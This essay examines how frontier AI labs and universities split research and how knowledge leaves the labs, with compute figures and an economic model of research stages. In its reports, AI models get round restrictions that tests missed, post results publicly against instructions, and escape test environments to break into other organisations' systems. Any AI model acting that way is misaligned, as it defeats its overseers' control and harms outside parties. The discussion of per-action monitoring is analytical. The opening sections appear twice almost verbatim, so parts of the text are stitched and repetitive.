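# How frontier AI labs and academia divide research, and how knowledge of bottlenecks leaves the companies

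## Who does AI research and what each side can see

Two groups do most AI research. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and study them before anyone else can. Researchers at universities, non-profits and public institutes write most of the papers, usually about models the companies have already released or smaller models of their own. The two groups read the same literature and go to the same conferences, but they learn of problems at different times.

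A case from 2026 shows the delay. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model that could work on a single problem for very long periods. The model got round restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring that follows a whole run of work instead of one action at a time. Outsiders could read about this in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, several weeks after staff regained access. A university researcher could have spent those weeks perfecting a monitor that judges single actions, with no way of knowing that OpenAI had already found that kind of control inadequate.

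Whether this division of work is productive depends on how far ahead the insiders are, how much of what they know gets out, and whether outside research addresses the problems that matter even when the researchers know less. People argue about this most openly in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, but the same question applies to AI research in general.

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. An outside researcher is anyone who does AI research but is not on a frontier lab's staff. A bottleneck is the problem that currently limits progress on a research goal, so that work on other problems gains little until someone solves it. For example, OpenAI wanted to use a long-running model safely, and the bottleneck was that tests and controls designed for short tasks did not detect the combined effect of many steps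 that each looked acceptable. A working assumption is something that researchers take for granted about how models are built or behave, and that insiders may already know to be false. In this example, the assumption was that checking each action is enough. False assumptions probably do more harm than not knowing about a bottleneck, because a researcher who relies on one may have to throw away finished work rather than only miss an opportunity.

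The information gap is the difference between what a lab's technical staff know and what a well-connected outside researcher knows at the same moment. Someone with friends at the companies may hear of a problem long before it is published, so comparing what the labs know with the published literature alone would exaggerate the gap. A channel is any route by which knowledge leaves a lab, such as a conference paper or a former employee.

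### Five kinds of inside knowledge

What insiders know falls roughly into five kinds: failed experiments, training methods, the capabilities of unreleased models, problems met in deployment, and plans.

Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, because conferences reward what worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason at length, is an exception. It includes a short section on two ideas that the company gave up. One was the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of an argument as well as the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. It also ran into reward hacking, where the model in training learns to score well without getting better at the task. The other idea was Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaGo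 used to explore many possible continuations and favour the promising ones. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, and the model meant to guide the search proved hard to train. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the course of research projects as graphs, points out that DeepSeek did not say when it made the two attempts relative to R1-Zero, the model that preceded R1, so readers cannot tell how much the team already knew when it tried them.

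Academics also leave things out of their papers. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked first authors, most of them academics, how many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) they had used. For 65 of the 140 papers where a comparison was possible, the first author reported more GPUs than the paper did, and respondents suggested that unreported experiments could explain the difference. But an academic's failed experiment is usually small enough for another group to repeat, if only by accident, while few people outside the labs could repeat a failed frontier experiment.

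Training methods cover the data, the order of the training stages, the rewards and the code. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with fully open source code. For several of the most resource-intensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also did not disclose the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the training data or how long training took.

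One method became public by mistake in 2026. OpenAI had its long-running model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which governs how much the model in training changes at each step. It then posted the result to the contest's public code repository, although its instructions were to post only to an internal chat. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it.

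The third kind of knowledge comes from internal deployment, a lab's use of a model in its own work before or without releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, says this period usually lasts months. Its example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the problems of the leading international mathematics competition, and that OpenAI did not then intend to release for months. OpenAI announced in the spring of 2026 that its long-running model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in July that model was still in limited internal use. Secrecy about capabilities is often partial, as in these two cases. Outsiders knew what the models had achieved but could not examine them to learn what a researcher would need to know, such as how often they fail and on what.

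Problems that arise in deployment are hard for outsiders to see because they appear in records of real use. OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be of low severity. Outside researchers could not have run this test because they did not have the sessions, and they cannot easily check the result. OpenAI chose what to report, and it concluded that limited release followed by correction works, which favours its own practice.

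A doctoral student wants a research topic that will still matter in three years, and that may depend on what the labs plan to build. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal forecast that the power capacity of its data centres would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. Someone who knew that figure early could better judge which compute-intensive methods would soon be routine at OpenAI, and which ways of saving compute would no longer be useful.

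### What publication cannot carry

Even if a lab published everything it could, some of what its staff know would stay inside the lab. This tacit knowledge is hard to write down because people gain it by doing the work, and it leaves the lab mainly when they do. For example, an engineer who has looked after several large training runs may sense from the shape of a curve that the next one is about to go wrong, but be unable to explain how to tell.

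Readers may also lack the knowledge they need to use outside research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use depends largely on what the firm already knows. They called this ability absorptive capacity. They cited psychological research, including an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the commands were for. They also cited studies of industry in which firms that did their own research made better use of other people's.

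On this view, research yields both results and the ability to understand other people's results. A firm that stays out of a field early on may be unable to catch up later, because it lacks the background to tell which news is important. Hiring one well-informed person to follow the field does not solve this problem. Cohen and Levinthal call such a person a gatekeeper and note that the gatekeeper's colleagues need enough background of their own to understand what the gatekeeper brings back.

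Cohen and Levinthal wrote about companies, so the step to university departments is an analogy, though I think the speedrun bears it out.

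## Who does AI research and what each side can see

Two groups do most AI research. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and study them before anyone else can. Researchers at universities, non-profits and public institutes write most of the papers, usually about models the companies have already released or smaller ones of their own. The two groups read the same literature and go to the same conferences, but they learn of problems at different times.

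A case from 2026 shows the delay. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model that could work on a single problem for very long periods. The model got round restrictions in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring that follows a whole run of work instead of one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described this publicly on 20 July, several weeks after staff had regained access. During those weeks, a university researcher could have been working on a monitor that judges single actions, with no way of knowing that OpenAI had already found that kind of control inadequate.

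Whether this division of work is productive depends on how far ahead company researchers are, how much of their knowledge gets out, and whether outside research addresses the problems that matter even when its authors know less. People argue about this most openly in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, but the question applies to AI research in general.

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. An outside researcher is anyone who does AI research without working for a frontier lab. A bottleneck is the problem that currently limits progress on a research goal, so that work on other problems gains little until someone solves it. For example, OpenAI wanted to use a long-running model safely, and the bottleneck was that tests and controls for short tasks did not detect the combined effect of a long series of steps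 that each looked acceptable. A working assumption is something researchers take for granted about how labs build models or how models behave, and that insiders may already know to be false. In the OpenAI example, the assumption was that checking each action is enough. False assumptions probably do more harm than not knowing about a bottleneck, because a researcher who relies on one may have to throw away finished work rather than just miss an opportunity.

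The information gap is the difference between what a lab's technical staff know and what a well-connected outside researcher knows at the same time. The definition specifies a well-connected researcher because someone with friends at the companies may hear of a problem long before it is published, so comparing the labs with the published literature alone would exaggerate the gap. A channel is any route by which knowledge leaves a lab, such as a conference paper or a former employee.

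### Five kinds of inside knowledge

What insiders know falls roughly into five kinds: failed experiments, training methods, the capabilities of unreleased models, problems met in deployment, and plans.

Failed experiments seldom reach print, because conferences reward successful ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason at length, is an exception because it includes a short section on two ideas the company abandoned. One was the process reward model, a second model that scores the steps of an argument rather than only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. It also said that such scoring leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without getting better at the task. The other idea was Monte Carlo tree search, which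 the game-playing program AlphaGo used to explore many possible continuations and favour the promising ones. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, and the model meant to guide the search proved hard to train.

Even this unusually frank account is incomplete. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the course of research projects as graphs, points out that DeepSeek did not say when it made the two attempts relative to R1-Zero, the model that preceded R1. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the team already knew when it made them.

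Academics also leave information out of their papers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers who had published on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. They asked how many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) each project had used. For 65 of the 140 papers that could be compared, the answer was higher than the published number, and respondents suggested that unreported experiments could explain the difference. But an academic's failed experiment is usually small enough for another group to repeat, if only by accident, while few people outside the labs could repeat one done at the frontier.

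A training method consists of the data, the order of the stages, the rewards and the code. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also did not disclose the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), the size of the training data or the length of training for several of the most resource-intensive models.

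One method left OpenAI by mistake in 2026. The company had assigned its long-running model to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which governs how much a model changes at each step of training. It then posted the result to the contest's public code repository, despite instructions to post only to an internal chat. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it.

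Labs learn about unreleased capabilities through internal deployment, which means using a model in their own work before or without releasing it. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, this period usually lasts months. The commentary's example is an OpenAI model that could perform at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition but would not reach the public for months. Similarly, OpenAI announced in spring 2026 that its long-running model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in July the model was still in limited internal use. In both cases outsiders knew of the achievement but could not examine the model. Labs often reveal a capability this way without disclosing how often the model fails and on what, which researchers would need to know.

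Problems found in deployment are hard for outsiders to see because they appear in companies' records of real use. OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards running. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be of low severity. Outside researchers didn't have the records, so they could not have run this test, and they cannot easily check the result. OpenAI also chose what to disclose, and it concluded that limited release followed by correction works, a conclusion that favours its own practice.

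A doctoral student wants a topic that will still matter in three years, which may depend on what the labs intend to build. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal forecast that its data centres would grow from 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. Someone who knew that figure early could better judge which compute-intensive methods would soon be routine at OpenAI and which ways of saving compute would no longer be useful.

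### What publication cannot carry

Even if a lab published everything it could, some of what its staff know would stay inside the lab. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work, is hard to write down, and moves mainly when the people do. For example, an engineer who has looked after several large training runs may sense from the shape of a curve that the next run is about to go wrong, but be unable to turn that sense into a rule.

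Knowledge can also fail to spread because the reader lacks the background to use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's "absorptive capacity", its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited psychological research, including an experiment in which students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood the underlying concepts. They also cited studies of industry in which firms that did their own research made better use of other people's.

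On this view, research produces both results and the ability to understand other people's results. A firm that stays out of a field early on may be unable to catch up later, because it lacks the background to tell which news is important. Relying on a few well-informed people to follow the field may not solve the problem. Cohen and Levinthal call such people gatekeepers, and note that their colleagues need enough background to understand what the gatekeepers report.

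Cohen and Levinthal wrote about companies, so applying their idea to university departments is an analogy, but the speedrun fits it well. Participants could use the new schedule because they were already training small models for the same contest. Far fewer people outside the labs would be able to use a finding about instability in a run on tens of thousands of chips. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a group whose members all share one specialised language may communicate well internally but stop taking in outside knowledge. A lab could ignore a useful outside result for that reason alone.

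### Who has the computers, the models and the papers

If people learn to use frontier findings largely by doing similar work, it matters who can afford to do it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit), up from about 400,000 a year earlier. Such estimates are tentative, but this one has a firmer basis than most because OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Chip makers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had less than half of what was running. Universities probably have little of the rest. In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, the private sector's share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft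 and Oracle had 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues also found that the accepted papers they studied, from 2022 to 2024, used a median of four GPUs. Comparing four chips with 1.7 million is crude, since the first figure is for one person and the second is for a company that also has to serve its customers, but the gap is still very large after allowing for that. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) put the companies' computing power at more than 1,000 times that of universities, and OpenAI's stock of computing power roughly quadrupled in the year after that paper was written.

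This kind of scarcity probably affects what people study. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. In the sample that Hao and colleagues collected, only work on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than other work, and just 13.3% of the papers dealt with it. Nearly half dealt with inference, which means running a finished model. Academic and company papers used similar numbers of GPUs, perhaps only because companies don't publish their largest experiments at conferences. Most papers in the sample didn't report a GPU count.

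Industry now builds almost all notable AI models, while academia produces most AI publications. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, five from industry and academia together, and one from academia alone. (Epoch AI selects the models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list is not exhaustive.) Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 and six of those from 2024, though recent counts can still change as citations accumulate.

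For a time, the people who built the leading AI systems also published how they did it. In 2017, researchers at Google described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Klyman and colleagues put the cost of that first model at under $1,000. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size and described the training data, but customers could use the model only through OpenAI's service. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size and design, the hardware, the data and the training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google spent almost $200 million on computing for its Gemini Ultra model that year. A method that costs so much to develop and use is a commercial asset in a way that the Transformer's was not. Google DeepMind later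 tightened its rules on what staff may publish.

Collaboration has not made up for the closure. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found that collaboration between academia and industry remained suppressed, but left open whether the two are also drifting towards different topics. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics described a culture of scepticism shaped by decades of unkept promises about AI, while one participant said that people in the labs remember past objections that proved false. Closeness to new models explains part of this divide. Another part may exist before researchers join a lab, since participants at the labs also remarked that academia's "deep believers" are often the ones who leave to join one.

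## The case that labs and universities divide the work well

Companies and universities differ greatly in resources and outlook, but they can still divide the work sensibly if each does what it is better placed to do. Labs have the chips and the unreleased models, and their managers can put a whole team on one problem. A professor can spend ten years on a question no customer has asked, and has no product to protect if the answer is awkward. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities should, in principle, take on the questions that companies neglect because the answers are too uncertain or too far off to interest investors.

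This division of research can work even if lab staff would do every kind of research better than university researchers. Lab staff have limited time, and doing work a professor could do leaves them less of it for work that only a lab can do.

*Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) separates published from private work by subject instead of by institution. Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, wrote it about leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. As he understood Anthropic's policy, training the best models and designing products "isn't research, and so it's not published", while safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage", so staff publish work on it. On this view, a company can keep its commercial methods private and still share what everyone needs to know. Carlini had also considered a university post and founding a non-profit. He chose a lab mainly because he could influence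 the design of large models before their release, and partly because he thought he was better at building things than at advising people, which is much of a professor's job.

This is one researcher's account of a policy, based on more than twenty hours of conversation with Anthropic's staff before he started work there. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. He also wrote that at Google DeepMind he had been able to publish only by forcing his papers through, regardless of the rules. Safety research can also be hard to separate from product work. OpenAI's monitoring of its long-running model, for example, was safety research, but it also allowed staff to resume using the model.

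The best data on specialisation come from *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The study compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and measured novelty by how unusual a combination of earlier work each paper cited. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper, and the difference in novelty remained after the researchers allowed for field, team size and seniority. Company papers had more influence, and those from 2015 were about 74% more likely than academic ones to be among the most-cited tenth of their year. In a separate list of well-known systems, companies produced 25 of the state-of-the-art models from 2022 and academic teams produced two.

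Papers by mixed teams of company and academic researchers resembled the work of whichever group supplied the first and last authors, who usually lead the research. They didn't combine the strengths of both groups, so joint projects probably can't replace independent university research.

A sceptic could read the same numbers less favourably, because an unusual set of citations may mean either that a paper explores new ground or that it deals with something few people need. In other sciences, novel papers tend to catch up in citations after a slow start, but these academic papers did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may move so fast that a paper nobody notices at once is soon obsolete. Their conference data also end before ChatGPT's release and before the labs became much more secretive.

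### Which stage belongs where

The economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) give a more exact version of the argument in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*. They argue that early research might belong in universities even if companies could patent and profit from every idea, because scientists like to choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so.

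In the model, a project has several stages and earns nothing unless all of them succeed. Each stage has one useful line of work, which succeeds with probability *p*, and an alternative that does nothing for the project. Scientists learn which line they prefer only after seeing the problem, and they prefer the useful one with probability α.

An academic earns a wage *R* and always follows the line of research they prefer. That line is also the useful one with probability α, so an academic stage succeeds with probability α*p*. A firm makes its scientists follow the useful line, so its stage succeeds with probability *p*. But with probability 1 − α its scientists must do work they find less attractive, which gives them a disutility *z*, so the firm must pay *R* + (1 − α)*z*.

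Let *V* be the value of reaching the next stage. The firm does better when

*pV* − *R* − (1 − α)*z* > α*pV* − *R*

which simplifies to *pV* > *z*. A stage belongs in a firm when the chance of success times the value of what comes next is greater than the scientist's dislike of being directed.

Suppose the finished product is worth 100, *p* and α are both 0.5, *R* is 1 and *z* is 10. The firm then pays a wage of 6 and the university 1. The calculation works backwards from the end of the project, carrying the better of the two results to the stage before.

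| Stage | Value of success | Worth in a firm | Worth in academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 0.5 × 100 − 6 = 44 | 0.25 × 100 − 1 = 24 |
| Middle | 44 | 0.5 × 44 − 6 = 16 | 0.25 × 44 − 1 = 10 |
| First | 16 | 0.5 × 16 − 6 = 2 | 0.25 × 16 − 1 = 3 |

The first stage belongs in academia and the other two in a firm. At the start, so much could still go wrong that success in the first stage is worth little, and cheap labour matters more than direction. Near the end, so much is at stake that avoiding wasted effort matters far more than saving on wages. Aghion and colleagues prove that it can never be best for a project to start in a firm and move to a university later.

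The example exaggerates the difference in pay. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that the difference was roughly 20–30% of salary for new biology PhDs with several job offers. They point out that this estimate leaves out scientists who would not work under direction at any wage, and whom only a university could hire.

Firms may also take over too early. In the example, the first stage is worth 2 to a firm, so a firm would pay for the idea at the outset, although the project would be worth more if it began in a university. Starting in a firm would raise the project's chance of success from one in sixteen to one in eight, but the extra wages would cost more than the better odds are worth. When employers can choose how many scientists to hire, an early sale can also reduce the chance of success. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues, the best plan keeps the first three stages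 in academia and succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after the first stage, it hires only about two scientists for the next one, and the project's chance of success falls to 4.4%.

The case for universities gets stronger if the alternative work sometimes starts a new field. A firm has no use for a discovery that is many stages from a product, so its scientists never look for one. In the three-stage example, the middle stage also belongs in academia if academics who leave the useful line produce new projects worth more than 12 on average. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, only one of which changed its core business during the period studied. They call this suggestive but not a sharp test. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a follow-up on mouse genetics by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, uses the model to predict that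 company researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

Real companies give some researchers a lot of freedom, as Carlini's career shows. Aghion and colleagues allow for this by assuming that managers have to spend effort to learn which line of research is useful, and leave scientists alone when they haven't learned it. Managers make more of that effort as a project nears a payoff, so the firm becomes less like a university over time. Google may be an example. Carlini called Google Brain, which he joined in 2018, by far the best place to do research in an open environment, but said getting papers approved became considerably harder over the following years. His complaint was about publishing, though, not about being told what to study. In the model, a firm can't bind itself to leave scientists alone, which is a reason to be cautious about the assurances he received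 from Anthropic.

### When early research needs many chips

Wages are the only cost in the economic model, but exploratory work in AI also uses a great deal of computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating artificial data and training models it never released. The share for final training was also low at two smaller Chinese companies, about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These are rough estimates, and many of the experiments would probably count as late-stage work in the economic model, such as tests of a method just before a large run. Still, the estimates show that finding out what works can cost much more than the final training.

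This alone doesn't move early research into the labs. Suppose each stage in the example also needs computing that costs 2, wherever it takes place. The first stage is then worth −1.5 in a firm and 0.25 in academia. A firm wouldn't do it, but a university still should if someone pays for the chips. If nobody does, the work doesn't happen. That is a real possibility for some problems, since a typical academic can use about four GPUs at a time. So the model supports giving universities more computing power and is a poor defence of the present distribution.

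Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which ideas matter. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern model to see how much each had contributed. Together, the innovations made training less than 10 times more efficient.

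Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, which it largely replaced, across a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A university group that compared the two only on very small models would have seen the Transformer's advantage but badly underestimated it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. They conclude that this kind of progress has favoured developers with more computing power.

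Yet most of these researchers were at MIT, and none of their models had more than 30 million parameters. They found the effect by measuring how the Transformer's advantage changed with model size, then extrapolated to much larger models. The extrapolation is uncertain, but the work shows that academics can study scale without a frontier lab's computers.

### How much undirected work is worth

The argument for specialisation also depends on how often researchers who follow their own interests do something useful. Leech (2020) tried to estimate this for AI safety in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Leech, then a doctoral student, was responding to claims that fewer than 100 people worked on making AI safe. Those counts left out academics whose work helps with safety but who don't describe it that way. For example, work on robustness, which stops noise from breaking a system,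 makes the system both more capable and safer. If some work on today's systems also helps with much more advanced ones, part of ordinary AI research counts as safety research.

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI, and assumed that their relevant work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI. A review of the dedicated field in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. Even with Leech's discount, 90,000 academics would match those researchers if about 0.6% of academic work were relevant.

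The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the discount should be much larger, because the core problems probably need "really focused attention" from people who are trying to solve them. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He also noticed that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then named two from a single year of the dedicated field that seemed more important. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones that came to mind. Another commenter thought that working without the right aim might reduce useful output by anywhere from 10% to 98%. At 98%, the share of academic work that would have to be relevant rises from 0.6% to about 6%.

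The strongest objection to a headcount is that some parts of safety can't substitute for each other. If a safe system needs both robustness and the right goals, thousands of papers on robustness won't make up for neglect of the goals, which would then be the bottleneck. One commenter also worried that most mainstream research advances capabilities at least as much as safety. Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair if the argument is only that outsiders produce a large amount of relevant work. It doesn't follow that they work on the bottleneck, and methods that academics invented and labs adopted would be better evidence of that than any headcount.

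One way to make academic work more useful is to give academics better problems. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay that argues for making safety a respected academic field, one reader suggested that safety specialists should define problems and leave academics to solve them. The precedent was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that became a public contest and led to a breakthrough in image recognition. Another commenter objected that companies often solve well-defined problems faster. He said that Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress in working out what individual parts of a neural network do. The essayist replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities.

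A third participant doubted that academics have long horizons, since the need to publish pushes them towards problems they can finish quickly. This is a serious problem for the case for specialisation, because freedom from managers is worth much less if academics choose what to study to meet the next conference deadline. Aghion and colleagues argue for weak incentives in academia for a related reason, and leave open whether rewarding citations produces fads.

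### What comes back from the labs

The model covers how ideas move from universities to firms but has almost nothing about knowledge moving back. A university can sell an idea to a firm at any stage, and if it doesn't, academics publish it and other academics can build on it. In AI this transfer is even easier, since labs can read the papers. A footnote on new lines of research that begin inside a firm assumes that the firm can't sell them to universities for anything near their full value, perhaps because universities can't judge them or because each university would rather let another one pay.

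*Academia x Industry* (2026), on research into the neighbouring field of chip design, argues that universities cannot keep their work in touch with practice on their own. It recommends that companies keep showing them new tools and methods through joint forums, talks and shared projects. Joint work is already common in AI. Of the 2025 preprints that *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* could classify, 7,441 had both academic and company authors and 2,594 had only company authors. The affiliations of another 16,462 were unknown.

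Contracts often get in the way of collaboration. *Position* (2026), a paper on agreements between companies and universities, describes a company with millions of real negotiation transcripts and academics with the methods to study them. Both stood to gain, but the academics had to publish to advance their careers, and the company had to protect models trained on its data. The paper treats this conflict as structural rather than as bad luck in particular negotiations.

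The three-stage example can show why the return flow matters if it allows for something Aghion and colleagues leave out, which is that academics may miss the useful line because they don't know which one it is. In their model, academics leave the useful line because they prefer something else, and a firm has to pay its scientists to give up the same preference, so α drops out of the rule. Ignorance also lowers a university's chance of success, but it doesn't raise the firm's wage bill. If it cuts the chance that academics work on the useful line from 50% to below 37.5%, the first stage is worth less than 2 in academia, and even the earliest research should be done in a firm.

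How close AI is to that point depends on the information gap. If insiders are only a few months ahead, as Shlegeris has since estimated, a researcher whose result is five years away probably loses little, but one who is improving a method the labs already use could lose the whole project.

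## The case that secrecy wastes outside research

Outside researchers who can't see what the labs are working on have to guess, and they can lose a project by guessing wrong. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, describes two such mistakes. A researcher may choose a problem that a lab has already solved and kept quiet about, or avoid an obvious problem on the assumption that a lab is working on it when none is.

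Outside researchers can repeat a lab's work or neglect an important problem, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Someone who fears repeating the labs' work will avoid whatever looks important to a lab. Suppose ten outside groups each think it 80% likely that a lab has a certain problem covered. All ten may sensibly work on something else. If their estimate is right, nobody works on one in five such problems.

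Secrecy also leaves outsiders relying on assumptions that insiders have dropped, such as the idea that a monitor can judge each action separately. If a student publishes a benchmark for monitors that work this way, other groups may also waste years competing on it.

Repetition probably does the least harm, because it has benefits that neglect lacks. The post points out that outside groups publish their version, so every lab can use it, and that repeating an experiment with a different set-up can show whether a lab's finding holds for other models. Labs also benefit from repeating each other's work, since a lab with its own safety team will probably understand a method better than one that copies it. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that doing research builds the ability to use other people's.

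The post does not measure how much work secrecy duplicates or deters, and its author calls parts of it speculative. One proposal for future work is to count the labs' safety papers over time. A falling count would show that labs were publishing less of this work, but it would not measure how much effort outsiders were wasting as a result.

Even a finding that a lab has announced may be hard to build on, because nobody else can repeat the work. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, Holz argued that outsiders are least able to verify the findings that matter most. Results from tests of unreleased models, and from experiments on containing them, mostly stay inside the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting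 this, but said that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) added that no independent institution could have made the companies disclose it.

Holz's point about discovery may be slightly too strong, since the victim of a break-in can notice it. But the victim's records wouldn't include what test the model was taking or which safeguard had failed, and someone would need both facts to design better containment.

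The problem may get worse if labs keep their most capable models internal. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 participants gave a clear opinion on what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also named pressures towards openness, including leaks, a culture of boasting, and the need to earn money from the models. These are forecasts from a small group. A lab could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one, in which case outsiders would be studying the weaker one.

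### A rough calculation

The three-stage example based on Aghion and colleagues can illustrate the loss from secrecy. In a university, the first stage is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 − 1 = 3, where the first 0.5 is the chance that academics follow the useful line of research. If secrecy cuts that chance to 0.3, the stage is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 16 − 1 = 1.4. The value of success stays at 16 because the later stages take place in a firm that knows which line is useful.

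The drop from 0.5 to 0.3 is invented, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate. The loss is also only 1 if a firm takes on the work, because the stage is worth 2 to a firm. A firm may not take it on if the problem matters to the public but leads to no product.

The amount of research wasted also depends on whether outsiders all make the same mistake. Aghion and colleagues assume that all the scientists at a given stage prefer the same line. A false working assumption can similarly mislead a whole field, and then hiring more people doesn't help. In Aghion and colleagues' eight-stage example, the same drop to 0.3 in each of the three university stages would cut the best plan's chance of success from 7.8% to about 1.7%.

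If each group instead makes its own guess about what the labs are doing, some will guess right. The field would then need about two-thirds more people to produce the same amount of useful work, which is a large but tolerable waste. So a lab willing to disclose only a little would probably do more good by saying which common assumptions have failed than by saying what it is working on.

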